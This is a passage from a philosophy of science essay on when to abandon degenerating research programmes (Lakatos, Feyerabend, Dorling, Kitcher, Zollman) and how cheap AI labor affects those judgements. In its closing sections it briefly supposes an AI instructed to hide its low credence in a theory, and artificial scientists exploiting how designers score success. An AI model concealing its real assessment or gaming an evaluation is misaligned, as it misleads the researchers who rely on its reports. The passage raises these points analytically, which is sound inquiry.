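These cases support Feyerabend's second premise, but they do not show how common recovery is, because they are famous for having recovered. A fair estimate would have to include the programmes that never did. Abandoning a programme also does more harm in some cases than in others. Chemists who abandoned Prout's hypothesis in 1860 delayed the discovery of isotopes very little, if at all, because isotopes were discovered through research on radioactivity. But neural networks recovered largely because a small group kept working on them.

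### Judging a programme without giving advice

Lakatos replied in print that Feyerabend had confused judging a programme with telling scientists what to do about it. In his view, a scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it, provided they don't deny its poor record or deceive themselves about the risk. Lakatos also wanted the scores of rival programmes on public display at all times.

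This rule restricts only what scientists say about their work, and leaves them free to continue it. In 2010, a supporter of candidate genes could have said that most replications had failed but that the studies were badly designed, but would have broken the rule by saying that replications had generally succeeded.

In *For and Against Method*, Motterlini (2013) makes fun of this in an imaginary dialogue between Lakatos and Feyerabend, paraphrased from their writings and those of other philosophers. Feyerabend objects that a thief could steal as much as he liked and still count as honest, provided he admitted it. Another joke, which Motterlini credits to Musgrave, compares Lakatos to a cookbook writer who explains how to make a good pizza and adds that readers may do as they please, as long as they keep a record.

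Lakatos thought journal editors should refuse to publish papers defending degenerating programmes and research foundations should refuse to fund them, which would leave their supporters to continue mostly in private. But an editor or a foundation then has to decide when a programme has had long enough, which brings back the time limit. Lakatos said that such decisions require common sense and should be open to appeal. An appeal would be hard to win, though, because a programme that cannot publish or pay for tests has few ways to improve its record.

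These penalties also worked better when research labor was scarce. A theorist without grants or access to journals could do little alone. Today a supporter of a programme with a modest budget can have AI systems repair its theories, derive predictions and draft papers, then post the papers online. Refusing funding still works where the tests require a laboratory or a telescope.

### Advice to a whole field

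A field can respond to a judgement that a programme is degenerating even if no individual scientist has to abandon it. In *Method or Madness?*, Musgrave (1976) proposed that most scientists should work on the more promising programme and fewer on a degenerating one, but he did not try to say which scientists should work on which. In Motterlini's dialogue, Lakatos gives similar advice, but only after assuming that past performance is some guide to the future. Without that assumption, a programme's record would give no one a reason to prefer or avoid it.

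Musgrave's proposal weakens both halves of the dilemma. If 90 of a field's 100 scientists are working on the degenerating programme, the field is going against his advice even though no individual is, so the advice is not empty. Because a few people stay with the degenerating programme, it still has a chance to recover.

The proposal does not say when the last researcher should leave a failing programme. Suppose the number working on it halves every five years, starting from 100. After 35 years the number is about 0.8, so in practice someone has to decide whether to keep the last researcher or end the programme. Automated labor removes this stopping point, because a field can cut a programme's share to a few dollars' worth of computing a month without ever reaching zero.

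Philosophers also disagreed about whether a theory of method should give advice. Lakatos and Worrall said it should not, while Musgrave argued that it should. The paper *Musgrave's "Appraisals and Advice"* (1978) criticises the premises of his argument, although its author did not accept Lakatos's answer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Lakatos, which Musgrave co-wrote, mentions his attempt to resolve Feyerabend's dilemma but still calls the dilemma "an open problem".

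### Waiting for a better rival

Scientists can also decide when to abandon a programme by comparing it with a rival instead of setting a fixed limit. In the dialogue, Motterlini has Lakatos say that it would be useless to decide in advance to reject a programme at its thirtieth or fiftieth degenerating version. The objective reason to reject it is a rival that explains the programme's past successes and also shows more heuristic power.

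A rule for abandoning programmes could say that scientists *may* drop a programme only when a better rival exists, or that they *must* drop it once one does. Lakatos clearly rejected the second rule when he allowed scientists to stay with a programme after a rival had overtaken it. A related rule, that scientists should always work on the best theory available, would have had bad results. Augustin Fresnel took up the wave theory of light in the early nineteenth century, when it was not clearly the best theory, and his work made it so.

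Whether Lakatos accepted the first rule is disputed. The philosopher Ian Hacking, among others, thinks he did. The Stanford Encyclopedia questions this reading because Lakatos seems to have thought people could rationally give up Marxism even without another theory of where capitalism was heading. The rule would also oblige people to keep believing a theory that showed every sign of being false, when they could admit that they do not know.

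The rule that a programme should be kept until there is a replacement makes more sense when people depend on the programme. Astronomers who dropped Newton's theory in 1900 would have had no way to calculate orbits. Doctors did not need candidate genes to treat depression, so psychiatrists could have abandoned the search for them without a replacement.

Worrall made the more modest claim in 1990 that nobody in the history of physics has rescued a highly degenerating programme when a progressive alternative was available. Motterlini has Lakatos make the same claim in the dialogue. Attempting such a rescue breaks no rule of logic, but it means choosing a strategy that seems never to have worked.

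Outside physics, the IQ case looks like a counterexample if Urbach was right that the hereditarian programme was ahead in 1974. Worrall makes an exception for very general ideas, such as atomism, that fade and later return in a new programme. This exception makes his claim hard to refute, because almost any comeback could count as an old idea in a new programme. Prout's hypothesis, for example, could be described as that or as the return of the same programme.

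Abundant labor should make rivals easier to develop, but how soon one overtakes a programme still depends on testing capacity.

### Why waiting cannot refute a hope of recovery

Formal learning theory, which the philosopher Kevin Kelly has applied to scientific method, shows why the time limit causes so much trouble. The theory models an inquirer who receives an endless series of results and gives a verdict after each one. The aim is to determine which questions some method of giving verdicts can settle, whatever the results are.

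Suppose each result is the success or failure of a novel prediction, and one success counts as recovery. An inquirer can then verify the claim "this programme will recover" without risk of error, by waiting for a success before announcing it.

No number of failed predictions can refute the claim that a programme will recover. However many failures an inquirer has seen before announcing that it will not, the next prediction could still succeed.

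The inquirer can do better by giving a provisional verdict. For example, the inquirer can say "it will not recover" from the start and change the verdict if a success arrives. This method eventually gives the right answer in every series and changes its verdict at most once, although before a success arrives the inquirer cannot be sure that the verdict will stand. An optimist who starts with "it will recover" may have to change twice, first after a long run of failures and then when a success comes.

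This gives some support to pessimism as a working assumption, but not to stopping all work. The method can correct a mistaken verdict only if someone keeps testing the programme's predictions.

Lakatos's standard is harder still to apply, because he asked for successes "every now and then", and one success does not guarantee another. No method can settle, even provisionally, whether a programme's successes will continue forever, because an opponent who chooses the results can defeat any method. The opponent supplies failures until the inquirer says that the successes are over, then supplies one success and starts again. If the inquirer says this every time, the successes continue forever even though the inquirer keeps saying they are over. If the inquirer eventually refuses to say it, the opponent supplies only failures from then on, and the inquirer never gives the right answer.

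A claim with a stated budget avoids these problems. "One of the next 14 novel predictions will succeed" is settled after 14 tests at most. The budget also makes it possible to calculate the risk in Feyerabend's second premise. If a fifth of a healthy programme's predictions succeed, and the tests are independent, the chance that it fails 14 in a row is

0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%

A budget of 21 tests reduces the risk to 0.9%, but a field that runs two tests a year would need ten and a half years to complete them.

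If a programme fails to recover within its budget, that refutes only the claim that it would do so, and supporters can still say that it will recover later. Feyerabend would ask why they should not have another 14 tests. They can have them, but they have to make a new claim, and the failure of the last one will be on the public record. Budgets therefore make Lakatos's demand for honesty more precise.

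The calculation also assumes a steady chance of success, which Prout's followers did not have. Before anyone could separate isotopes, they could not have told from their failures, however many, whether their programme would eventually recover.

### Counting attempts instead of years

Perhaps Feyerabend's dilemma looks unanswerable only because philosophers measured the limit in years. If AI systems can try more repairs in a month than a human field tries in a generation, the number of attempts might provide a better limit. The argument would be:

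1. Years are a poor measure of how thoroughly researchers have tried a programme, because three people may be working on it or three thousand.
2. The number of repairs that they have made and tested is a better measure.
3. AI systems can make and record repairs very quickly.
4. A field can therefore set its limit in tested repairs and reach it soon enough for the limit to be useful.

Ten researchers who each make two repairs a year will make 600 in thirty years, and a system that makes 100 a week would make the same number in six weeks.

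The first premise is right, and so is the second if the repairs are serious and different from one another. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, an AI agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours after weak tests, so the count meant very little. People could also manipulate the count. A critic could use up a programme's allowance by having a system try 600 silly repairs, while a supporter could describe a hundred failed repairs as versions of one.

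The conclusion does not follow from the third premise in fields that can run few tests. At two tests a year, testing 600 repairs would take 300 years.

A deeper objection is that the protective belt has no limit, so after 600 failed repairs there are still infinitely many left to try. Lakatos wrote that when nature shouts no, human ingenuity may always be able to shout louder. The result from learning theory applies to attempts as well as to years, because it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

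The value of an attempt also depends on the tools and knowledge available at the time. Someone who tried 10,000 ways of training large neural networks on a computer from 1975 would mainly have learned that the computer was too slow. A limit on attempts should therefore apply only to those made with the field's current instruments, data and neighbouring theories, and the field should reconsider the programme when these change.

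A field does not have to show that a programme is finished before moving its resources elsewhere, and this is the best reply to the objection about the unlimited belt. Suppose a field can run 20 tests a year and has given half of them to a programme for five years without a success. If a fifth of a rival's predictions succeed, those 50 tests would have produced about ten confirmed predictions. The field gives up those confirmations by continuing with the programme, and pointing to untried repairs does not reduce that loss. Supporters would have to show that testing the next repair is worth more than testing something else.

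Degeneration gives a field a reason to stop sharing its scarce resources with a programme, but it doesn't set a point at which everyone must abandon it. This distinction matters more when labor is abundant. When a repair took a scientist several months, the other work they could have done in that time was a reason to stop. If an AI system can write another repair for a few cents, that reason almost disappears, though testing the repair or asking an expert to read about it still takes resources. Abundant labor therefore removes a practical limit on repairs, so fields have to set budgets for tests, computing power and expert attention.

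Abundant labor could still help with the other half of Feyerabend's dilemma by making it less harmful to abandon a programme too early. When human researchers leave a programme, much of what they know about it is lost as they retire. If a programme has a complete log of its repairs, tests and failures, AI systems might be able to restart it within days when a new instrument or discovery changes its prospects. Someone would still have to notice that the new result matters to the old programme. For neural networks, twelve years passed between Werbos's thesis and the work that made backpropagation widely known.

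## Giving up belief in a hard core and giving up work on it

A scientist can abandon a programme in several ways, which Feyerabend treats as a single act in his dilemma. In 2010 a psychiatrist might have come to doubt that a handful of genes have large effects on depression, stopped citing the early findings as established, or stopped running studies of candidate genes. Someone can have good reason to do one of these without the others.

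### Belief, acceptance and pursuit

Someone who lowers their credence in a hard core from 0.9 to 0.5 now thinks it as likely to be false as true. Accepting a theory means treating it as established, for instance by using it as a premise without defending it again, while pursuing it means working to develop it.

In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it, or working on it. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, adopt his distinction and explain how the standards for each differ. Analogies and rules of thumb are weak reasons to accept a theory, but they can be good reasons to work on it. A field can also pursue several incompatible theories at once.

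In *Theory Pursuit*, Whitt (1990) describes how many nineteenth-century chemists put years of work into John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it. One of them, Edward Frankland, did not want anyone to think he believed in the theory blindly.

Any of the three attitudes can also change while the other two stay the same:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Only credence | An astronomer in 1900 is less sure of Newton's law because of Mercury, but still calculates orbits with it and looks for repairs. |
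| Only acceptance | A field tightens its standard of evidence. A geneticist is as confident in a gene as before and keeps studying it, but stops citing it as established. |
| Only pursuit | A chemist who has finished measuring the composition of water moves to another topic, still sure of the result and still relying on it. |

Philosophers disagree about how accepting a theory relates to believing it. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, notes that some scientific realists think accepting a theory involves believing it is at least approximately true, while some anti-realists deny this. *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003) discusses Richard Jeffrey's view that scientists should only supply probabilities and let other people act on them. On this view, acceptance has no role of its own, but scientists still have to decide what to work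 on.

### When blaming the protective belt is rational

Jon Dorling used probabilities in 1979 to show that scientists can reasonably keep a hard core after a failed prediction. His example was the Moon, which appears to speed up very slightly over the centuries. Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory, and astronomers considered it a triumph. John Couch Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, so the same observations now contradicted the prediction. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and gave up an auxiliary hypothesis, that tidal friction and similar effects are too weak to matter. (Tides slow the Earth's rotation, so the days get longer and the Moon seems to move faster.)

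Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, repeats the calculation, supposing that an astronomer began with a credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory and 0.6 in the auxiliary, and treated the two as independent. If both are true, the observed result cannot occur. If the auxiliary is false, some unknown influence is at work, and the result is about equally likely whether or not Newton's theory is true. If only Newton's theory is false, the result is much less likely, because most rival theories did not predict it either. He estimates that the rivals that would have predicted it held only a fiftieth of the probability.

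| Newton's theory | Auxiliary | Credence before | Relative chance of the result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| False | True | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0012 |
| False | False | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.4012. Dividing by this total gives the new credences:

Newton's theory: 0.36 / 0.4012 ≈ 0.897

Auxiliary: 0.0012 / 0.4012 ≈ 0.003

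Nearly all the blame falls on the auxiliary. Dorling had first thought this was because the astronomer trusted it less than Newton's theory, but other starting credences showed that the rivals matter more:

| Core before | Auxiliary before | Share of rivals that predict the result | Core after | Auxiliary after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1/50 | 0.90 | 0.003 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 1/50 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
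| 0.60 | 0.90 | 1/50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | All | 0.08 | 0.91 |

In the second and third rows, the auxiliary starts out more credible than the core but still gets most of the blame. The last row applies the same method to a case that Dorling discusses without these numbers. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism, whereas nearly every rival theory allowed them to rise. When living standards rose, Marx's supporters could not reasonably put all the blame on an auxiliary.

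### What eight failed repairs do

One failed prediction hardly affected credence in Newton's theory, but a series of failed repairs can have a large effect. Suppose that after the first failure a programme's supporters try eight repairs, and each makes a new prediction that fails. The earlier model of repeated tests used failure rates of 0.5 for a sound core and 0.9 for an unsound one. At those rates, each failure is five ninths as likely if the core is sound as if it is unsound.

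Dorling's result of 0.897 corresponds to odds of 900 to 103 in favour of the core. Eight failures reduce these to

(900/103) × (5/9)⁸ ≈ 0.079

which is a credence of about 0.07. Credence drops below one half at the fourth failure:

| Failed repairs | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the core | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Someone can always suggest a ninth repair, whether the hard core is true or false, so the suggestion is not evidence either way and does not raise the credence again. Only the result of testing the repair would be evidence about the core.

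The same reasoning applies if other researchers are still extending the programme. If they believe in the core after studying the same record, their judgement may be some evidence for it. But their work on the programme shows little about what they believe, as Frankland's case illustrates. A researcher can therefore rationally stop believing in a hard core while colleagues continue to publish new versions.

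The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, so it would have misled Prout's followers, whose purifications of chlorine all failed for the same reason.

### Where the starting credences come from

Mayo (1996), in *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes*, denies that Dorling solved Duhem's problem, because his method shows what follows from a set of opinions but not which opinions are right. A scientist who thought tidal friction very unlikely to produce the observed result, and who knew of plausible rivals to Newton's theory that predicted it, could swap the two hypotheses' figures and get probabilities of 0.003 for Newton's theory and 0.897 for the auxiliary hypothesis.

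Mayo also thinks a figure of 0.003 is too strong a claim. When Adams corrected the calculation, astronomers knew only that they had not ruled out an error in the auxiliary. To conclude that the auxiliary was false, they needed separate evidence that the tides were slowing the Earth's rotation. In Mayo's view, scientists solve such problems by testing the auxiliary severely, and they would tell someone who offered only credences to find evidence.

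Differences in starting credence matter less as failures accumulate, though sometimes this happens slowly. A supporter who starts at 0.99 instead of 0.9 still has a credence of 0.47 after the first failure and eight failed repairs. About four more failures lower it to 0.08. A sceptic who starts at 0.5 is already below 0.01 after the first eight repairs fail.

Theories nobody has thought of yet are harder to deal with. Mayo cites Abner Shimony's advice to give the theories under discussion fairly low credences, which leaves plenty of probability for the unknown ones. Dorling's astronomer leaves only 0.1 for all alternatives to Newton combined, known and unknown. Dorling tried to allow for unknown rivals in his estimate of one in fifty, but nobody can calculate what an unknown theory predicts. In 1880, for example, no astronomer could have said how likely Mercury's extra motion would be under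 general relativity.

Researchers who have low credence in one hard core may therefore put most of their probability on "something else", which gives them nothing definite to work on. They need some other reason to choose one project over another.

### What makes a theory worth pursuing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) thought this choice was a matter of economics. Hypotheses come in a flood, he wrote, but testing each one costs a great deal of time, energy and money. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, turn his idea into a formula:

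worth of pursuing an idea = expected scientific value − expected cost

The expected value of working on an idea is the sum of the values of accepting it, rejecting it, and remaining undecided, each multiplied by its probability. Rejecting an idea can be valuable, so researchers may have good reason to work on one they think is false if they can eliminate it with little work.

If a field can run only a limited number of tests, it should compare the expected gain per test. Suppose programme A has a 7% chance of a success worth 100 units, programme B has a 90% chance of a success worth 6 units, and each needs two tests.

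A: 0.07 × 100 / 2 = 3.5 per test

B: 0.90 × 6 / 2 = 2.7 per test

Programme A is the better one to work on, even though it will probably fail. If its next prediction needed four tests instead, its gain would drop to 1.75 per test and the field should choose B, even though nobody's credence had changed. In practice the values are hard to estimate, and Duerr and Fischer think scientists usually have to weigh them by judgement.

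AI can change which ideas are most worth pursuing by changing the resources needed to investigate them. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues imagine a scientist with 100 ideas that all take the same resources to investigate, of which the first is the most valuable. If an AI system makes the other 99 take far fewer resources, the scientist may do better to pursue those. They also warn of "efficiency traps", in which scientists pursue poor ideas because AI makes it easy. Easy repairs to a failing programme could be such a trap.

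Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, applies similar standards to experiments: how much scientists would learn, how likely the experiment is to succeed, and whether it is feasible. Assessing experiments this way suits a field with far more ideas than tests, because one experiment may bear on several programmes.

### How a community should divide its labor

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argues that it can make sense for a scientist who cares only about believing the truth to work on the less likely of two theories, if she belongs to a community. He imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule, either by using X-ray photographs or by building models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them, and the chemists never find the structure because only model-building would have worked.

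In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds with n people working on it is

p(1 − e^(−kn))

where p is the method's chance with unlimited labor and k is how quickly extra people help. The first few people add the most. If N people are available and the two methods cannot both succeed, the best number to assign to the stronger method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

The model works equally well for research programmes. Suppose that there are 100 researchers, k is 0.05, and the two programmes have prospects of 0.6 and 0.3. The formula gives

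n = (5 + ln 2) / 0.1 ≈ 57

The chance of success is 0.83 if 57 people work on the stronger programme and 43 on the weaker one, but 0.60 if all 100 work on the stronger one.

People who want a prize may divide themselves nearly as well. If the members of the successful group all have the same chance of winning it, some researchers will move to the less crowded programme to improve their odds. In this example they stop moving when the split is 72 to 28, and the chance of success is 0.81. (Kitcher's simpler approximation gives 67 to 33, but it is less accurate when extra people help this slowly.)

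Even a programme with poor prospects can warrant many researchers. If the weaker programme's chance is 0.07, the same as the credence after eight failed repairs, the formula still assigns it 28 or 29 of the 100 researchers. Its share reaches zero only when its chance falls below about 0.004.

Kitcher's model for choosing between two theories justifies work on the less probable theory in fewer cases, because it includes the benefit of having everyone develop the true theory immediately. Suppose this benefit is worth 10 units, having everyone on the false theory is worth -10, and settling the question by dividing the labor is worth 6. If a true theory has a 50% chance of overcoming its problems, the field should divide only when the credences in the two theories differ by less than 0.3, so it should divide at 0.6 and 0.4 but not at 0.7 and 0.3.

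Sometimes a programme needs a minimum number of people before it makes much progress. Suppose that two programmes each need 30 people to reach their full chance of success, which is 0.6 for the stronger and 0.3 for the weaker, and that all 100 researchers work on the stronger one. Each researcher then has a 0.6% chance of winning the prize. Under Kitcher's formula, someone who moves to the weaker programme alone has only a 0.1% chance, so nobody moves. If a laboratory director moves with a group of ten, each member's chance rises to almost 0.8%. Kitcher concluded that some "local autocracy" can help science. Today one researcher with ten capable AI agents might be able to start work on the neglected programme without persuading anyone else.

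### What Strevens and Zollman changed

Kitcher assumed that only one method could succeed. In 2003 Michael Strevens considered what happens if several can, and asked why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He answered that a second discovery of the same thing adds little for society. Giving all the credit to the first finisher therefore steers more people towards the stronger programme than rewarding every success would. In the example with prospects of 0.6 and 0.3, if the programmes succeed or fail independently, the best split moves from 57 and 43 to about 63 and 37.

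Kevin Zollman dropped the assumption that researchers know each programme's prospects at the start. In his models, published from 2007 onwards, researchers learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they communicate with. One of his examples is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. In 1954 Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, and most researchers lost interest. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea in the 1980s, and it proved right for most ulcers.

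Suppose, for example, that an established method works 50% of the time and a new one works 60% of the time, but nobody knows the new method's success rate. If the first team tries it ten times, they have a 17% chance of getting four or fewer successes, which would make the new method look worse. If everyone hears about this result and goes back to the old method, no one collects the data that would correct the mistake. If nine other teams each complete ten trials before they hear, the chance that all nine also get four or fewer successes is about one in ten million.

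Zollman found that communities sometimes reach the truth more often when they share results less widely, although they take longer. Stubbornness among researchers can have the same benefit, but a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may stay divided for too long. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of hard problems. AI agents that share one database would face such a problem if they had few tests and the programmes' success rates were close. They could then all drop a good programme at the same time.

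### Cheap labor and scarce tests

Kitcher's formula gives different advice about labor and tests. Suppose a field has to divide tests instead of people, and the other numbers stay the same.

| Tests available | Stronger programme | Weaker programme | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 17 | 3 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 57 | 43 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 507 | 493 | 0.90 |

If the field has fewer than 14 tests, it should give all of them to the stronger programme. The exact split hardly matters with 1,000 tests, because both programmes then have almost all they can use. The field should give tests to a programme with prospects of 0.07 only if it has at least 43 in total.

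A field that has abundant AI labor but can run few tests can therefore continue theoretical work on many programmes, deriving predictions and looking for better repairs, while it tests only a few. It could choose to test a programme when that programme yields a prediction that takes fewer resources to check or is more informative than its rivals' predictions. Penn and Bauer similarly describe support for a project as a share of resources that changes over time, rather than a single decision about its worth.

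### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Kitcher was grateful for stubborn minorities like Alexander du Toit and the few other geologists who kept developing Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move continents. The theory later proved right. The physicist Max Planck complained about people who stubbornly oppose new theories, and wrote that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

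Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested Planck's remark in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active. They compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had worked with about 31,000 similar subfields whose leading scientist had not died.

After a scientist's death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison. Other scientists published 8.6% more, and within five years they had fully made up for the decline. Their output of papers that ended up in the top 1% for citations rose the most, by about 38%, while their output in the bottom quarter did not increase.

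Most of the additional papers came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. These papers addressed the subfield's main topics but drew on research from outside it, and were less likely to build on the dead scientist's work. The effect was stronger for the most accomplished scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge them. Direct obstruction does not explain why outsiders had stayed away, because only three of the 452 scientists had sat on grant review panels in the five years before they died, and only three had edited journals.

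The study measures what scientists work on and provides little evidence about what they believe. The dead scientists may have held correct views, and the newcomers' papers did not generally overturn their subfields' assumptions. So the study supports a weaker claim than Planck's, namely that who leads a subfield affects which ideas other people pursue in it. If a widely used AI model had a similar influence, outsiders might wait a long time for a chance to enter the subfield, because the model does not retire or die and its developer may train the next version on much of the same literature.

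### What an AI would need to give up a hard core

An AI system that can calculate probabilities correctly may still be unable to abandon a programme. It would also need at least a revisable representation of the hard core, a lasting record of failures, and enough authority to redirect effort.

Adam, the robot that studied yeast, had a simple way of giving up belief in a hypothesis. Ross King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Adam stored competing hypotheses as logical statements and revised their probabilities after each experiment. People could see exactly which hypothesis had lost support. But Adam could choose only among hypotheses it could express in the language its designers had given it. King considers the question of how a machine can change that language and invent its own concepts unresolved. Replacing a hard core often requires this kind of change, as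 when Einstein replaced gravitational force with curved spacetime.

A language model doesn't store Newton's law as a single statement that someone could delete. Its developers can have it keep an explicit list of hypotheses and credences outside the network, but the assumptions it learned in training may still influence which hypotheses it lists.

The record of failures matters because an AI often starts each task afresh. Suppose eight separate runs each test one repair, and every repair fails. Each run starts with a credence of 0.90 in the core and finishes at 0.83. None gets near 0.07, the credence that all eight failures together would support. A shared record would solve this, provided it includes every failure and shows which tests depended on the same assumptions. King recommends machine-readable records of where each claim came from, which would make both conditions easier to check.

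Who can redirect research effort depends on institutions as well as software. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, expect people to go on setting the main directions of research and allocating resources, even if artificial scientists can explore without human input. An AI could then lower its credence in a hard core and recommend a different programme, while people decided whether to stop the work. Many junior scientists are in the same position, since they can rationally give up a belief but can't close the project.

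Krenn and Champion also suggest testing rules of scientific method as policies in simulated worlds. One group of artificial scientists might keep a hard core until a better rival appears, while another drops it after a fixed number of failures. Researchers could compare how often each group finds the world's real laws. They would have to vary the worlds widely, because a policy can do well by exploiting how its designers score success.

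### When instructions or training fix the core

People can instruct an AI to assume a programme's hard core and find the best repair. This instruction determines what the AI works on, but the AI can still report a credence of 0.07 in the hard core. Lakatos's negative heuristic is a similar instruction, and he thought scientists could rationally follow it if they were honest about the programme's record. An instruction that also made the AI hide its low credence would break that condition.

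Musgrave objected that even Newtonians did not all protect their hard core by decree. Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos: A Critical Appraisal*, suggests that they kept the inverse-square law because they could partly explain it. An influence that spreads evenly from a point, as light does, weakens with the square of the distance because it is spread over spheres whose area grows at that rate. Asaph Hall's proposed exponent of 2.00000016 had no such explanation. Scientists who keep a core for a reason like this can change their minds when the reason fails, whereas an AI that keeps it only because of an instruction has to wait for someone to change the instruction.

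Training could fix a hard core more firmly. Under Bayes' theorem, a credence of exactly 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence. An AI trained to behave as if it had that credence in a core would defend it just as well after 8,000 failures as after eight.

One view is that this AI cannot rationally keep or give up the core, because evidence has no influence on what it does. If training caused its confidence, then on this view its arguments for the core are only rationalisations. But education also shapes what human scientists believe. Many philosophers of free will, known as compatibilists, think that what shaped a person does not matter as long as the person can still respond to good reasons. By that standard, training prevents rational belief only if no amount of evidence would change the AI's mind.

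Others find this too lenient when someone has designed the outcome. A teacher usually gives students reasons that they can later question, while a developer could choose a conclusion and train a model to defend it. Some philosophers would also deny that a language model has beliefs, and would say that only the people who use it can give up a hard core. Functionalists, who identify beliefs by what they do, would count a state of the model as a belief if it guided predictions and choices and changed in response to evidence.

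Researchers could test the compatibilist standard without settling whether AI systems have beliefs. They could give an AI many simulated research records, half from worlds where the hard core is true and half from worlds where it is false. If the AI's credences and choice of experiments were the same for both kinds of record, its training or instructions would have fixed its commitment to the core.

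An AI that never gives up might still be useful to a field. It could cheaply keep developing an unpopular programme, as du Toit did with continental drift, provided that other researchers did not treat its confidence as evidence. But if copies of it did most of the field's work, few researchers would be left to develop a rival programme.
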